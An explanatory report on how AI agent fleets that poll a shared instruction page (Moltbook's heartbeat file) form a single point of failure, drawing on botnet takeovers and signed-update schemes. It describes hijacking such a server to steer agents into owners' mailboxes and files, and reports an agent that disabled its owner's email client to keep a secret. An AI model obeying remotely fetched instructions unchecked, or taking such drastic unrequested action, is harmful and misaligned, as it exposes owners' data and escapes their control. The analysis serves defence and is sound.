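# Centralized periodic instruction updates as a single point of failure for fleets of AI agents

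## How a shared instruction server ties a fleet of agents together

In January 2026 the operators of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a setup file for agents to read on joining. The file included an instruction to fetch a page from Moltbook's server "and follow it" if four or more hours had passed since the last check. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quoted the instruction and wrote that users had better hope the site's owner never betrayed them or lost control of the site.

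Software has downloaded updates from vendors' servers for decades. With AI agents, the update can now be ordinary prose, which the agents read and act on. Anyone who edits that text changes the behaviour of every agent that reads it, without touching the machines the agents run on. This makes the server a single point of failure, a part whose failure can bring down the whole system even if every other part works.

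### The parts and the polling cycle

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text interface for running commands on a computer). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and adds that an agent plans and acts over many rounds, not in a single reply. A fleet is any number of agents or machines that take instructions from the same source. They can have different owners, as they mostly do on Moltbook.

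Polling means checking a server at intervals for anything new. A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent to run periodic tasks without a user request. An instruction file is text, often in the formatting language Markdown, that an agent reads as directions for its behaviour. The update channel is the path by which new code or instructions reach a fleet. It consists of the servers, domain names, accounts that can edit files, and any cryptographic keys used to authenticate updates.

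A timer starts each polling cycle. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that runs agents continuously on a user's own machine, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, according to its *Heartbeat* documentation. The owner can change the interval or limit wake-ups to certain hours, and the framework postpones a wake-up when other scheduled work is running. At each wake-up, OpenClaw sends the model a standing message in the slot where a user's request would normally go, with an order to read a local file called HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. The owner lists chores in that file, such as looking for urgent mail. If the agent has joined Moltbook, the file also contains the line about fetching a page.

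The model compares the current time with the time it recorded at its last visit to Moltbook. With a 30-minute heartbeat and a four-hour rule, the agent visits on every eighth wake-up. On each visit, it downloads Moltbook's page, also called heartbeat.md, into the model's context, the text the model uses to work out what to do next. The model then uses its tools to follow the page's instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes this routine as checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Finally, the agent records the time and goes idle until the next heartbeat.

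An owner who checks only the local file won't see when Moltbook's instructions change. The file sits on the owner's disk, where the owner can read and edit it, but for Moltbook it contains only a line pointing to a remote page. Someone at Moltbook can rewrite that whole page without changing the local file. OpenClaw also sends no heartbeat results to outside chat channels unless the owner turns that on. ClawHub is a registry where OpenClaw users share skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a task. The automated review on ClawHub's *Molt Skills* page flagged a later version of the line, roughly because it sets up a lasting routine that follows remote instructions without the user reviewing each action.

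### Why designers choose it

Developers usually set up periodic updates so they can fix problems after deployment. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, treats automatic updates as the key to fixing security flaws at scale in small connected devices. Many of these devices have no screen, and some stay in service for years or sit where sending a technician would cost too much. The same update system can also deliver configuration data and let an operator change how a device behaves after installation. Nearly all of this applies to agents. If a developer finds that an instruction leads agents to leak passwords, a corrected page reaches every polling agent within one interval.

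A shared server is also appealing because it applies the same rules to every agent. Anthropic offers organizations a central settings page for Claude Code, its coding agent. An administrator edits the settings once, and each copy of the program picks them up when it next starts or at its hourly check. A company can thus forbid a dangerous action for all its programmers, including those who would never have changed the setting themselves. Anthropic does not yet support separate settings for different groups within an organization, so an administrator's mistake also reaches every user. If the settings include shell commands that run automatically, users in interactive sessions see an approval dialog first, which provides some check on the administrator's control.

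Polling also works behind home routers and company firewalls, which generally block connections opened from outside but let machines inside open connections outward. To push instructions to a laptop, a server would need a way through that block. A laptop that polls only has to reach the server, and Claude Code's central settings accordingly require only network access to Anthropic's server. Anthropic recommends delivering settings this way for organizations that have no device-management software, or whose users work on machines the organization does not manage.

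These are good reasons, and cutting the channel would not remove the danger. If a thousand agents have the same uncorrected flaw, an attacker who finds it can attack them one after another. But the channel can repair only agents that can still reach it. Anthropic's engineers evidently had this in mind. When Claude Code starts up with a saved copy of the central settings, it does not apply certain values, including network proxies and login credentials, until the server has confirmed them. Otherwise a bad value from an earlier download could redirect or block the request that would replace it.

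### Three ways to go wrong

A mistaken update comes from an authorized sender, who may misjudge how the model will interpret a sentence or delete a line without realizing that it was preventing unwanted behavior. The channel then delivers the error as designed. Checking the sender's identity doesn't catch these mistakes, because the sender is genuine. Staged release, in which a small share of the fleet gets the change first, can help.

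Many agents acting at the same moment can do damage even when the instruction is correct. If a thousand agents visit a website at evenly spaced times over four hours, the site gets one visit every 14.4 seconds, which almost any site can handle. If the instruction sets a specific time, or all the agents come back online together after an outage, the thousand visits arrive at once. Simultaneous sell orders, or emails to one address, would cause a worse problem. Each agent has acted correctly, so an owner who examined one agent's log would see an ordinary request.

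In a hostile takeover, an attacker gains the power to write the instructions. This can happen by breaking into the server, stealing an administrator's password, or acquiring a domain name that the server's owner let lapse. Any of these is enough, because the agents follow whatever the channel delivers. The attacker can then use the agents' tools to reach the mailboxes and files that the agents' owners have opened to them. Willison's remark about Moltbook covers both this case and the similar one in which the server's rightful owner turns on the users. Checking the sender can stop some intruders, but it can't stop the rightful owner, who holds the keys needed to pass the check.

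### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call what these cases have in common a common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the intergovernmental agency for nuclear energy, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, a 2022 paper on software in digital control systems, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that carries it to several components. In a polling fleet, the bad file is the cause and the polling is the coupling mechanism. A defence can make bad files rarer or weaken the coupling between the file and the fleet.

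Coupling between agents makes a difference that the average number of failures does not show. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures that year is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether the agents fail for separate reasons or all for the same one.

If each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the causes are separate, most years bring between four and sixteen failures. The chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year is 10^-2000, which is effectively zero. If the agents share a single cause of failure, that chance rises to 1%, and in all other years none of them fail.

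A good record is therefore weak evidence that a shared channel is safe. The fleet with the shared cause has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, and during those years it looks better than the fleet that loses ten agents a year.

Real systems fall between these extremes, and the beta-factor model is the most widely used way of describing the middle. It splits each component's probability of failure, *q*, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike all the components together, and the rest comes from causes that strike them one at a time:

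- shared part: β × *q*
- independent part: (1 − β) × *q*

Suppose β is 0.1 and *q* is still 1%. The independent part is 0.9%, or about nine failures in an ordinary year. The shared part is 0.1%, or one loss of the entire fleet every thousand years on average. That loss averages out to one agent failure a year, so the expected total is still ten. But the chance of losing the whole fleet in a given year is now about one in a thousand, up from 10^-2000. Cutting β to 0.01 lowers that chance only to one in ten thousand. For a large fleet, the shared part accounts for nearly all the risk of total failure, even when it causes a tiny share of all failures.

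The model also shows that a backup may add little protection. Two fully independent agents, one checking the other's work, would both fail in 0.01% of years. With β at 0.1, both would fail in about 0.11% of years, roughly eleven times as often. If an operator adds a second agent for safety but both agents poll the same server, the second one adds much less protection than it seems to.

The percentages are illustrative and were not measured in any agent fleet. Even for nuclear plants and railways, engineers often estimate β by scoring checklists about design and operating practice, which rest on generic assumptions. The simple model also assumes that every shared failure hits every component. A bad instruction may not affect every agent, because some will not have polled yet and two models may interpret the same sentence differently. The effect of polling delay, at least, is easy to quantify.

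### What the polling interval changes

Suppose 1,000 agents poll one server at times spread evenly around the clock. A bad file is online for exactly one hour before someone restores the good one, and an agent that has fetched the bad file keeps using it until its next poll.

If 1,000 agents poll every four hours, 250 of them fetch the bad file during the hour the server hosts it. Each keeps it for four hours, which makes 1,000 agent-hours under bad instructions. If the agents poll every 30 minutes, all 1,000 fetch the bad file twice during that hour and replace it at the following poll. Each has it for one hour, so the total is again 1,000 agent-hours. Moltbook has used both intervals. Working from archived copies of the site's files, Zerhoudi and colleagues date its change from four hours to 30 minutes to February 5, 2026.

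| Bad file online for one hour | Poll every 4 hours | Poll every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that receive it | 250 | 1,000 |
| Time each agent keeps it | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Total exposure | 1,000 agent-hours | 1,000 agent-hours |
| Number of times agents fetch it | 250 | 2,000 |
| Longest wait for the good file once restored | 4 hours | 30 minutes |

The totals agree because the interval cancels out. Each fetch of the bad file exposes an agent for one interval, so halving the interval doubles the number of fetches and halves the exposure from each. If polls are evenly spread, total exposure depends only on the size of the fleet and how long the bad file stays up.

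It is unclear how evenly real agents poll. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured the gaps between posts for 7,807 Moltbook accounts and found that only 26.5% posted at regular intervals, but an agent can poll on schedule and post only occasionally. Shapira and colleagues, who ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks, report that scheduled tasks frequently failed to fire. If the bad hour falls at random, uneven polling doesn't change the average number of affected agent-hours, but it widens the range around that average. If all 1,000 agents polled at the same instant every four hours, a bad hour would miss them all three times in four and otherwise catch every one, affecting 4,000 agent-hours. An attacker who knew the schedule would choose an hour when the agents polled.

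The next poll may not clear out a bad instruction. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, which the framework feeds back to the model on every turn. If a bad page from the server leads an agent to write something into those files, restoring the page does not remove it.

Agent-hours are also the wrong unit for actions that take a moment and cannot be undone. Shapira and colleagues saw how drastic a single decision can be when one of their agents, asked to keep a secret but lacking a tool to delete the email that contained it, disabled its email client altogether. A conversation prompted that decision, not a shared file, and someone could presumably set the client up again, but nobody can recall a private document that an agent has sent to a stranger. If the bad file calls for one such act, the harm is proportional to the number of agents reached,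 and the 30-minute interval causes four times as much harm as the four-hour one. If agents repeat the act at every fetch, as they might with a payment, it causes eight times as much. Even if the operator took the file down after ten minutes, it would already have reached about 333 agents at the shorter interval and about 42 at the longer.

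## Botnets and the seizure of their command servers, 2005 to 2021

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic. The infected computers, called bots, receive instructions from a command-and-control server. Researchers and police have taken over several of these servers, and their accounts show what happens to a fleet when someone else gains control of its update channel.

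### How a botnet takes orders

In some botnets, every bot logs into a chat channel and waits for a command. In others, each bot polls a web server, much as an OpenClaw agent polls Moltbook. At each poll, the bot uploads any data it has stolen and acts on the reply. Both designs let the operator send commands to every bot from one place.

At first, researchers studied botnets by letting malware infect a laboratory machine and recording its traffic. In a chat-based botnet, they could sometimes see which other machines had logged in, a technique that Freiling, Holz and Wicherski described in 2005. If the botnet used a web server instead, they saw only what the server sent to their own machine. They needed access to the server to count the other infected machines or find out what the botnet was stealing.

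The server was also the easiest part to capture. Bots usually look up their server by its domain name, and the registrar that manages the name can point it at a different machine. Defenders call this sinkholing. Changing one record diverts every bot that looks up the name, without anyone touching the infected computers. But sinkholing requires the registrar's help, and Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues complained in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* that some registrars were notoriously unwilling to give it. The police could also seize the server itself.

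Botnet operators understood the weakness too. Some kept changing the IP address behind their domain name, so that seizing one machine achieved little. The domain name was still a single point of failure, so other operators began changing it as well.

### The Torpig takeover, 2009

The Torpig malware stole bank logins, card numbers and passwords. It arrived on a victim's computer as a module of Mebroot, another malicious program that hid deep in the system and could install, replace or remove modules. Mebroot contacted its own server every two hours, while Torpig contacted a different server every 20 minutes to upload what it had stolen. Torpig's server replied with either an acknowledgement or a settings file that listed target banks and backup servers and set the polling interval.

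To find its server, each Torpig bot computed a list of domain names from the current date and tried them in order until one gave a valid reply. If a registrar shut down one name, the bots moved on to the next. Every bot computed the same list, so the operators and anyone who had reverse-engineered the program always knew which domains the bots would try.

This design kept the operators in control only if they registered each name before anyone else did, and they did not register the names far enough ahead to ensure that. The bots also accepted any server that replied in the right format, and other researchers had broken Torpig's light scrambling of its messages by the end of 2008. Stone-Gross and colleagues, a security group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out which names the bots would try during the three weeks from January 25, 2009, and bought them.

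The group prepared for well-meaning people to attack its server by using two registrars and two hosting companies, choosing hosts known for ignoring abuse complaints. It switched on the server on January 19, six days before the bots were due to make contact, and 359 infected machines connected at once, probably because their clocks were wrong. On January 31 one of the group's two domains went down after an abuse complaint, but the bots kept connecting through the other.

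Over ten days the server received nearly 70 GB of data, including 1,660 credit and debit card numbers and login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. Using a wide range of black-market prices, Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that this financial data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million. Most victims did not know their computers were infected. One wrote, in a message that Torpig copied, that the computer was fixed and the virus was gone.

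The researchers could have sent orders to the bots but chose not to. They answered every bot with the plain acknowledgement, because a bot that got no valid reply would have moved on to domain names the criminals already held. A blank settings file might have stopped Torpig from targeting banks, but they decided against sending one in case it changed the malware's behaviour on a critical machine, such as a hospital server. They passed the stolen data to internet providers and law enforcement so that victims could be warned.

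Stone-Gross and colleagues lost control of Torpig on February 4, 2009, eleven days before their domain names ran out. The criminals still held Mebroot's channel, which had much stronger encryption, and used it to send out a new version of Torpig that computed different names. The researchers could not explain why the operators had waited so long. The bots had two update channels, and whoever held the one that could replace the other ultimately controlled them. Someone securing a fleet of agents would likewise have to establish who controls every channel that can rewrite the agents' software or settings, including those that seem to have nothing to do with instructions.

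### Why addresses are a poor count of machines

The takeover also gave the researchers an unusually good count of a botnet's size. Most earlier estimates relied on IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections on the internet. During the ten days, 1,247,642 different addresses contacted the researchers' server. But each Torpig bot also sent an identifier computed from its hard disk. The researchers combined this identifier with other details, removed machines that seemed to belong to other researchers, and arrived at 182,800 infected computers, which meant the address count was nearly seven times too high.

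Internet providers caused most of the inflation in the address count by giving the same customer a new address from time to time. One infected machine used 694 addresses in ten days. Some countries' providers did this more than others, which also distorted comparisons between countries. Italy and Germany had the most infections when counted by address, with the United States third, but the United States came first when counted by machine.

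| Country | Addresses | Infected machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.8 |

Counting addresses can also underestimate a botnet's size, because computers in an office or home often share one public address. In one group of such networks, the researchers found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses. This undercount doesn't reliably cancel the overcount, which grows with time. More than three quarters of the bots appeared in the first 48 hours, but new addresses kept appearing at a steady rate throughout the study. A month of observation would therefore have made the botnet look far larger than ten days did, even with no new infections.

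A company that serves instructions to agents will have the same problem if it counts addresses in its server logs. It needs an identifier for each installation, and even those can be unreliable. In 2,079 cases, the other details sent with a Torpig identifier did not match. The company should also say whether it is counting all machines seen over a period or only those active at once. Torpig had 182,800 machines over ten days but only a little over 60,000 active at any one time. The smaller number better estimates how many machines a bad instruction would reach within one 20-minute polling interval.

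### Conficker makes the channel harder to take

Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008, also computed domain names from the date. Its first two versions each produced 250 names a day, and a coalition of defenders blocked their registration. The operators responded with a third version in March 2009. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) found that it chose from 50,000 candidate names a day, spread over 110 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .ca). To block the names, defenders now needed the cooperation of registries all over the world.

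Buying the names was out of the question. At the prices of the time, $5 to $10 a name, Stone-Gross and colleagues put the cost at $91.3 million to $182.5 million a year:

- 50,000 names × 365 days = 18.25 million names a year
- 18.25 million × $5 = about $91.3 million
- 18.25 million × $10 = $182.5 million

Making the list longer took only a small change to the program, but it made the operators slower to reach infected machines. Each machine tried just 500 of the 50,000 names, once a day, so a single name controlled by the operators would reach about 1% of the machines on a given day. Earlier versions had gone through their whole list every two or three hours.

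Conficker's other protection, a signature check, mattered more. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran analyzed the first two versions and confirmed that an infected machine ran a downloaded file only if the file carried a valid digital signature. The worm contained the public key for checking signatures, while the operators kept the private key needed to make them. A defender who registered one of the domain names could therefore count the infected machines that contacted it but could not give them orders, although the same method had given the California group control of Torpig.

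Conficker's operators maintained this system with some care. They adopted a new cryptographic function within weeks of its publication, and when the function's designers fixed a flaw, the next version of the worm included the same fix. Porras and colleagues described Conficker as, at its core, a secure updating service for millions of computers.

Conficker had spread because Microsoft's security updates had not reached the computers it infected. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on October 23, 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, and Windows machines that received automatic updates were safe from that attack. Conficker's third version switched off the Windows services that delivered security patches, which could have repaired the computer, and gave the criminals an update channel that only they could use.

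The third version also let infected machines pass files directly to one another. According to SRI International, where Porras and colleagues worked, two machines that connected would compare version numbers, and both would end up with the newer signed file. Peer-to-peer control leaves no central server for the police to seize, but it does not by itself keep intruders out. Stone-Gross and colleagues cite Storm, an earlier peer-to-peer botnet, where Kanich and other researchers posed as members of the network and changed the links in its spam. Conficker's machines checked the signature on every file, whichever machine had supplied it, so the botnet's security depended on keeping the private key secret. The operators had removed the server as a single point of failure, but anyone who stole that key could have commanded the whole botnet.

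Many criminals never went to this trouble. In May 2026, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC) and the Dutch police announced that they had taken down a botnet of at least 17 million devices, all of which depended on 200 servers in the Netherlands. The network went offline when the hosting company disconnected those servers. NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026) identifies the botnet as Asocks.

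### The police update to Emotet, 2021

The researchers who controlled the Torpig botnet had declined to change anything on victims' computers. Twelve years later, police forces from several countries decided to make such changes.

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to computers they had infected through email attachments. The buyers installed their own malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes an infrastructure of several hundred servers, built partly to survive takedown attempts.

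Three main servers lay beneath all the others. The Dutch magazine Computable, which interviewed two of the police investigators, reports that in September 2020 the criminals moved two of the three from Russia to the Netherlands. Until then the Dutch police had only been able to watch the traffic. A Dutch law in force since 2019 let them break into a suspect's computer, but only on Dutch territory and under strict conditions. They entered the servers at night, when the criminals were less active, and studied how the botnet was run.

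On January 26, 2021, the police locked the operators out and replaced the Emotet program on the servers with a file of their own. The bots were already set to collect new versions automatically, so the police did not need to break into the infected computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the police intended the bots to download the file "during an already-programmed Emotet update". Once installed, the file cut the bots off from the criminals and made them report to police servers. It left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed.

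Emotet's operators gave it some protection by running it as three separate campaigns, each with its own servers and cryptographic keys. A bot from one campaign could not communicate with another. This separation did not stop the police, who were working from the operators' own servers.

The published figures for Emotet's size differ by a factor of about thirty. Investigators identified some 1.6 million addresses of computers that appeared to have been infected between April 1, 2020 and January 17, 2021. In the talk *Gefangen im Netz*, Bertram (2022), one of the German prosecutors on the case, says that a little over 50,000 systems were diverted to the police servers. Many of the others had probably been cleaned or switched off by then. The Torpig count suggests that some computers were also counted more than once, under different addresses, during the more than nine months of observation.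 At Torpig's ratio of 6.8 addresses per machine, the 1.6 million addresses would represent about 235,000 computers, and the true ratio may well have been higher over so long a period.

The police file also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet on April 25, 2021, at 1 p.m. by each computer's own clock. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* quotes the German federal police as saying they first needed to identify the affected systems, to secure evidence and let users clean their machines completely. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, had guessed at a similar motive.

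Their analysis also shows that part of the police code failed. It removed the entries that made Emotet start with the computer, but failed to move the Emotet file to another folder. That seems to have done no harm, and Bertram says the criminals' program stayed behind in quarantine. Still, police programmers had months to test a short routine, and it went slightly wrong on machines whose owners had never heard of it.

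Nobody has published a count of the computers the police file cleaned. Segura said in Duo's *Law Enforcement Update Kills Emotet on Infected Devices* that the number of computers that fetched the file might not match the number that ran the uninstaller, partly because antivirus programs could have blocked it in the meantime. Emotet came back before the end of the year. BSI (2021), the German federal cybersecurity office, warned that a new version was arriving on computers already infected with TrickBot. Emotet had spread TrickBot, among other programs, and the police file had not removed it.

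### The right to use someone else's botnet

The January operation raised a legal question because the police ran their own code, without asking, on the computers of people who had committed no crime, in countries where the police had no authority. The Torpig researchers had avoided this question by sending only acknowledgements. Hasherezade and Segura called the practice "a thorny topic" even when the intentions are good. They noted that the American affidavit carefully stated that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the file.

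German prosecutors had to assemble a legal basis from several parts. Bertram describes a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure of the criminals' infrastructure with the use of technical means, and that covered systems that investigators had not yet discovered. Critics in Germany still argued that the federal police had exceeded their powers. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine worried that removing malware could damage a computer with an unusual configuration, and that hostile states could follow the example and disguise attacks as clean-up campaigns.

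Governments have since moved towards allowing more such operations. In April 2021 the FBI deleted hundreds of hidden access tools that hackers had left on organizations' email servers, and did so without the owners' consent. In 2026 the Dutch police removed malware from infected websites and told the owners about it. A German bill published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, would give the federal police explicit powers to redirect traffic and to read, delete or change data on computer systems to stop cyberattacks. The need for such a bill suggests that the critics of the Emotet operation were at least partly right.

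The legal status of whoever ran the server had no effect on how the bots behaved. Torpig's bots accepted a server run by university researchers because it replied in the right format, and Emotet's bots installed a police file because it was on the servers they routinely contacted for updates. A rival gang in the same position could have given either fleet new orders. If a fleet accepts anything sent from the expected address, whoever controls that address controls the fleet. Conficker's signatures were the only measure in these cases that prevented this.

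### Where lawful agents differ

People who connect an agent to Moltbook choose to do so and can leave by deleting a line from a file. The owner of an infected computer never agreed to join a botnet and usually does not know about it. Even an owner who finds the infection may have trouble removing it, since Conficker's third version shut down security programs as fast as they started. A company needs no court order to send a correction to its customers' agents, because the customers signed up to receive its updates.

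A takeover by well-meaning outsiders could also harm lawful fleets. Emotet did nothing useful for its victims, so cutting its command channel did them little harm. Agents may depend on their command channel for security fixes and for the work their owners want done, and a court or registrar that shut down the server would stop both.

An owner's consent covers only the operator they signed up with, not someone who later takes over the address. The right to disconnect helps only once the owner notices that something is wrong. An owner who checks the agent once a week could notice seven days late, and by then an agent that polls every 30 minutes would have fetched instructions 336 times.

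## Signed updates and what they guarantee, 2008 to 2017

In 2008, researchers at the University of Arizona examined whether ordinary software updates were safe from a dishonest server. They studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Most Linux distributions (editions of Linux, each with its own software collection) rely on outside organizations to run mirrors, servers that hold copies of the distribution's files.

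For *A Look In the Mirror* (2008), Cappos, Samuel and colleagues invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a fictitious administrator. They rented a server for $200 a month and offered to mirror Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five accepted. Thousands of computers, including military and government ones, then contacted the mirrors, according to the University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*. The team served only correct, up-to-date files. Seven of the ten package managers they studied supported digital signatures, but all ten had flaws that a dishonest mirror could have exploited without stealing a key.

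### What a signature adds to an encrypted connection

Like Conficker's operators, publishers sign files with a private key, and receivers check the signatures with the matching public key. Signing software computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The receiver's program recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. A match means that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file.

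An encrypted connection, such as HTTPS, protects a file only while it travels. The receiving program checks that it has reached the right server, and nobody along the way can read or change what the server sends. But if an intruder rewrites one sentence of an instruction file on the server itself, HTTPS delivers the altered sentence to every agent that polls. A signature would expose the change, unless the intruder can also use the private key. *Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023) makes the same point about package managers, that a secure connection does not help if an attacker has compromised the repository, the server that hosts the packages.

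HTTPS also depends on certificate authorities, organizations that vouch for which key belongs to which website. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, warn that a single authority can endanger the updating program on every user's machine if it makes a mistake, has its key stolen or gives in to a government. VeriSign, one of these authorities, once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an impostor. In 2010, Firefox's built-in updater and Google's updaters for Windows and Mac still relied entirely on certificate authorities.

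### Old files with valid signatures

A file's signature stays valid even after the publisher finds a dangerous flaw in the file. In a replay attack, a server sends the old file as though it were current. In a freeze attack, the server keeps sending the client the same response, which hides later versions. An attacker can do either without the private key, using only copies of files that the publisher has already signed and publicly released.

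Most package managers in the 2008 study would not replace an installed program with an older version, so an attacker could replay an old version only when the user was installing a program for the first time. An agent that rereads a web page at each poll lacks even this protection unless its software records which version it last saw. If an operator corrected an instruction that led agents to leak passwords, anyone who controlled the server could restore the old page with its valid signature.

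The harm a dishonest mirror could do depended on what the distribution had signed. If the distribution signed each package separately, the mirror could mix old packages from different dates. If it signed one list of the whole collection, the mirror had to offer the collection as it stood at a single past moment, which gave the attacker fewer flaws to choose from.

Cappos and colleagues used 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror to estimate how many clients an attacker could compromise, assuming that 25 outdated package versions were exploitable. The estimate was about 900 clients for package managers that accepted mixtures of versions from different dates, a quarter of the number for those with the weakest protection. It was fewer than 500 for package managers that required a consistent past collection, and zero for those that used a signed list and properly checked its age. The 900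 and 500 figures are upper bounds because the researchers picked the 25 versions at random and could not tell new installations from updates.

Some distributions tested their mirrors automatically, but a dishonest operator could recognize the testing computer and send it correct files while sending old ones to everyone else. The checks therefore had to run on each client. The researchers proposed that clients refuse any list older than the last one they had seen, and that each list carry an expiry date. By February 2009 most major distributions had begun making changes, but *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) reported that some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users.

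### The Update Framework

The attacks on mirrors did not compromise the publisher's private key, but in August 2008 intruders broke into the signing systems of two Linux distributors. At Fedora, staff typed the key's passphrase on the server the intruder had entered. Anyone who captured the passphrase could have taken control of every Fedora machine that installed an update. Fedora then distributed a replacement key in a package signed with the suspect key. At Red Hat, an intruder obtained valid signatures on malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key itself safe, but it had no secure way to make clients reject the malicious packages.

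Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) on the assumption that attackers will sometimes steal keys. TUF grew out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity network. It divides signing among four roles with separate keys, including the snapshot role, which the 2010 paper called "release". An offline key is kept on a device with no network connection.

| Role | What its signed file lists | Where its key belongs | Suggested time to expiry |
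|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | Up to several years |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file clients may install | Offline | About the time until the next release |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, though some projects automate it | A little longer than the usual gap between changes to the targets file |
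| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot file | Online, signing automatically | One or two days if mirrors update daily |

A client comes with a trusted copy of the root file. TUF does not solve the problem of getting that first copy safely. After that, according to the TUF specification, each update goes through these checks:

1. The client looks for a root file numbered one higher than its own. It requires enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones, which stops an attacker from substituting their own keys. It also requires the number to be exactly one higher, which stops a rollback to an earlier file. It repeats this until it finds no newer root file, then rejects the latest if it has expired, which limits a freeze attack.
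2. The client downloads the timestamp file up to a size limit, so that a server cannot fill the disk with endless data. It checks the signature to stop forgery, the version numbers to stop rollback, and the expiry date to stop a freeze.
3. The client checks the snapshot file against the hash and version number in the timestamp file. This stops a mix-and-match attack, in which a server combines files that never belonged together. The client checks the signature and expiry date as before, and makes sure that no targets file has gone back to an earlier version or vanished from the list, which would be another form of rollback.
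4. The client compares the targets file with the snapshot file's entry, again to prevent mix-and-match, and checks its signature against forgery and its expiry date against a freeze.
5. The client downloads the update itself, stopping at the size given in the targets file to prevent an endless download. It then compares hashes, which exposes any altered or substituted file.

If a check fails, the client abandons the update, reports the problem, and leaves the next step to the software that uses TUF. An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and TUF only ensures that the client can detect this.

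An agent may not detect a replayed timestamp file until the file expires. Suppose the file is valid for one day and an attacker starts replaying it as soon as the operator signs it. An agent that polls every 30 minutes could accept the stale file 48 times before it expires. A shorter validity period would reduce this exposure, but it would also give the operator less time to repair a broken signing server. If the repair took too long, the expiry check would cause a common-cause failure in which every client stopped accepting updates at about the same time.

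### What a thief gains from each key

Someone who steals only the timestamp key can hide new updates until one of the other files expires, but cannot introduce a malicious update. The targets key alone is useless to a thief, because clients also require matching snapshot and timestamp files. A thief with all three keys can install malicious software. Since some projects keep the snapshot and timestamp keys on connected machines, Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that the targets key may in practice provide nearly all the protection.

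An operator who discovers that a key has been stolen signs a new root file that lists its replacement. Changing the root keys requires signatures from both the old and new keys. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs two signatures from old keys and three from new ones. The server keeps every past root file, so a client that has been switched off for years can follow the chain of files one step at a time. Fedora's client software had no such chain to follow in 2008. An attacker who controls the server can still withhold the new root file until the client's current one expires, so giving root files a long life gives the attacker more time.

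A thief who steals enough root keys can appoint new keys for every role, and this scheme has no way to recover. The TUF specification advises operators to assume that the affected machines already contain malware. The operator then has to deliver a new root file by some other route.

TUF can also limit how many users a stolen key endangers. The targets role can delegate authority to another key that is valid only for certain files. In a prototype for PyPI, the public collection of Python libraries, Samuel and colleagues created a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. A thief with one developer's key could then sign only that developer's libraries. The list of roles was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, close to the 446 KB that PyPI's unprotected installer already downloaded on each run. Moore and colleagues report that PyPI, the software registry Docker Hub, IBM and the monitoring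 company Datadog were using TUF by 2023.

### The arithmetic of threshold signing

TUF allows any role to require signatures from several keys, a practice called threshold signing. A file carries a list of ordinary signatures, and the client counts the valid ones, at most one per key.

Suppose thieves steal each key with probability 5% over some period, and that each theft is independent of the others. A system with one key falls with probability 5%. If two of three keys must sign, the system falls only when thieves obtain two or more:

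- exactly two keys: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%
- all three keys: 0.05³ = 0.0125%
- total: 0.725%, or about 0.73%

The factor of 3 is the number of possible pairs of stolen keys. The two-of-three system is about seven times less likely to be compromised than the single key. It also still works if one key is lost, which matters because an operator who cannot sign cannot send out corrections. The last column below uses the same 5% probability for the operator losing each key, for instance through a broken device.

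| Signatures required | Thieves can sign | Operator can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |

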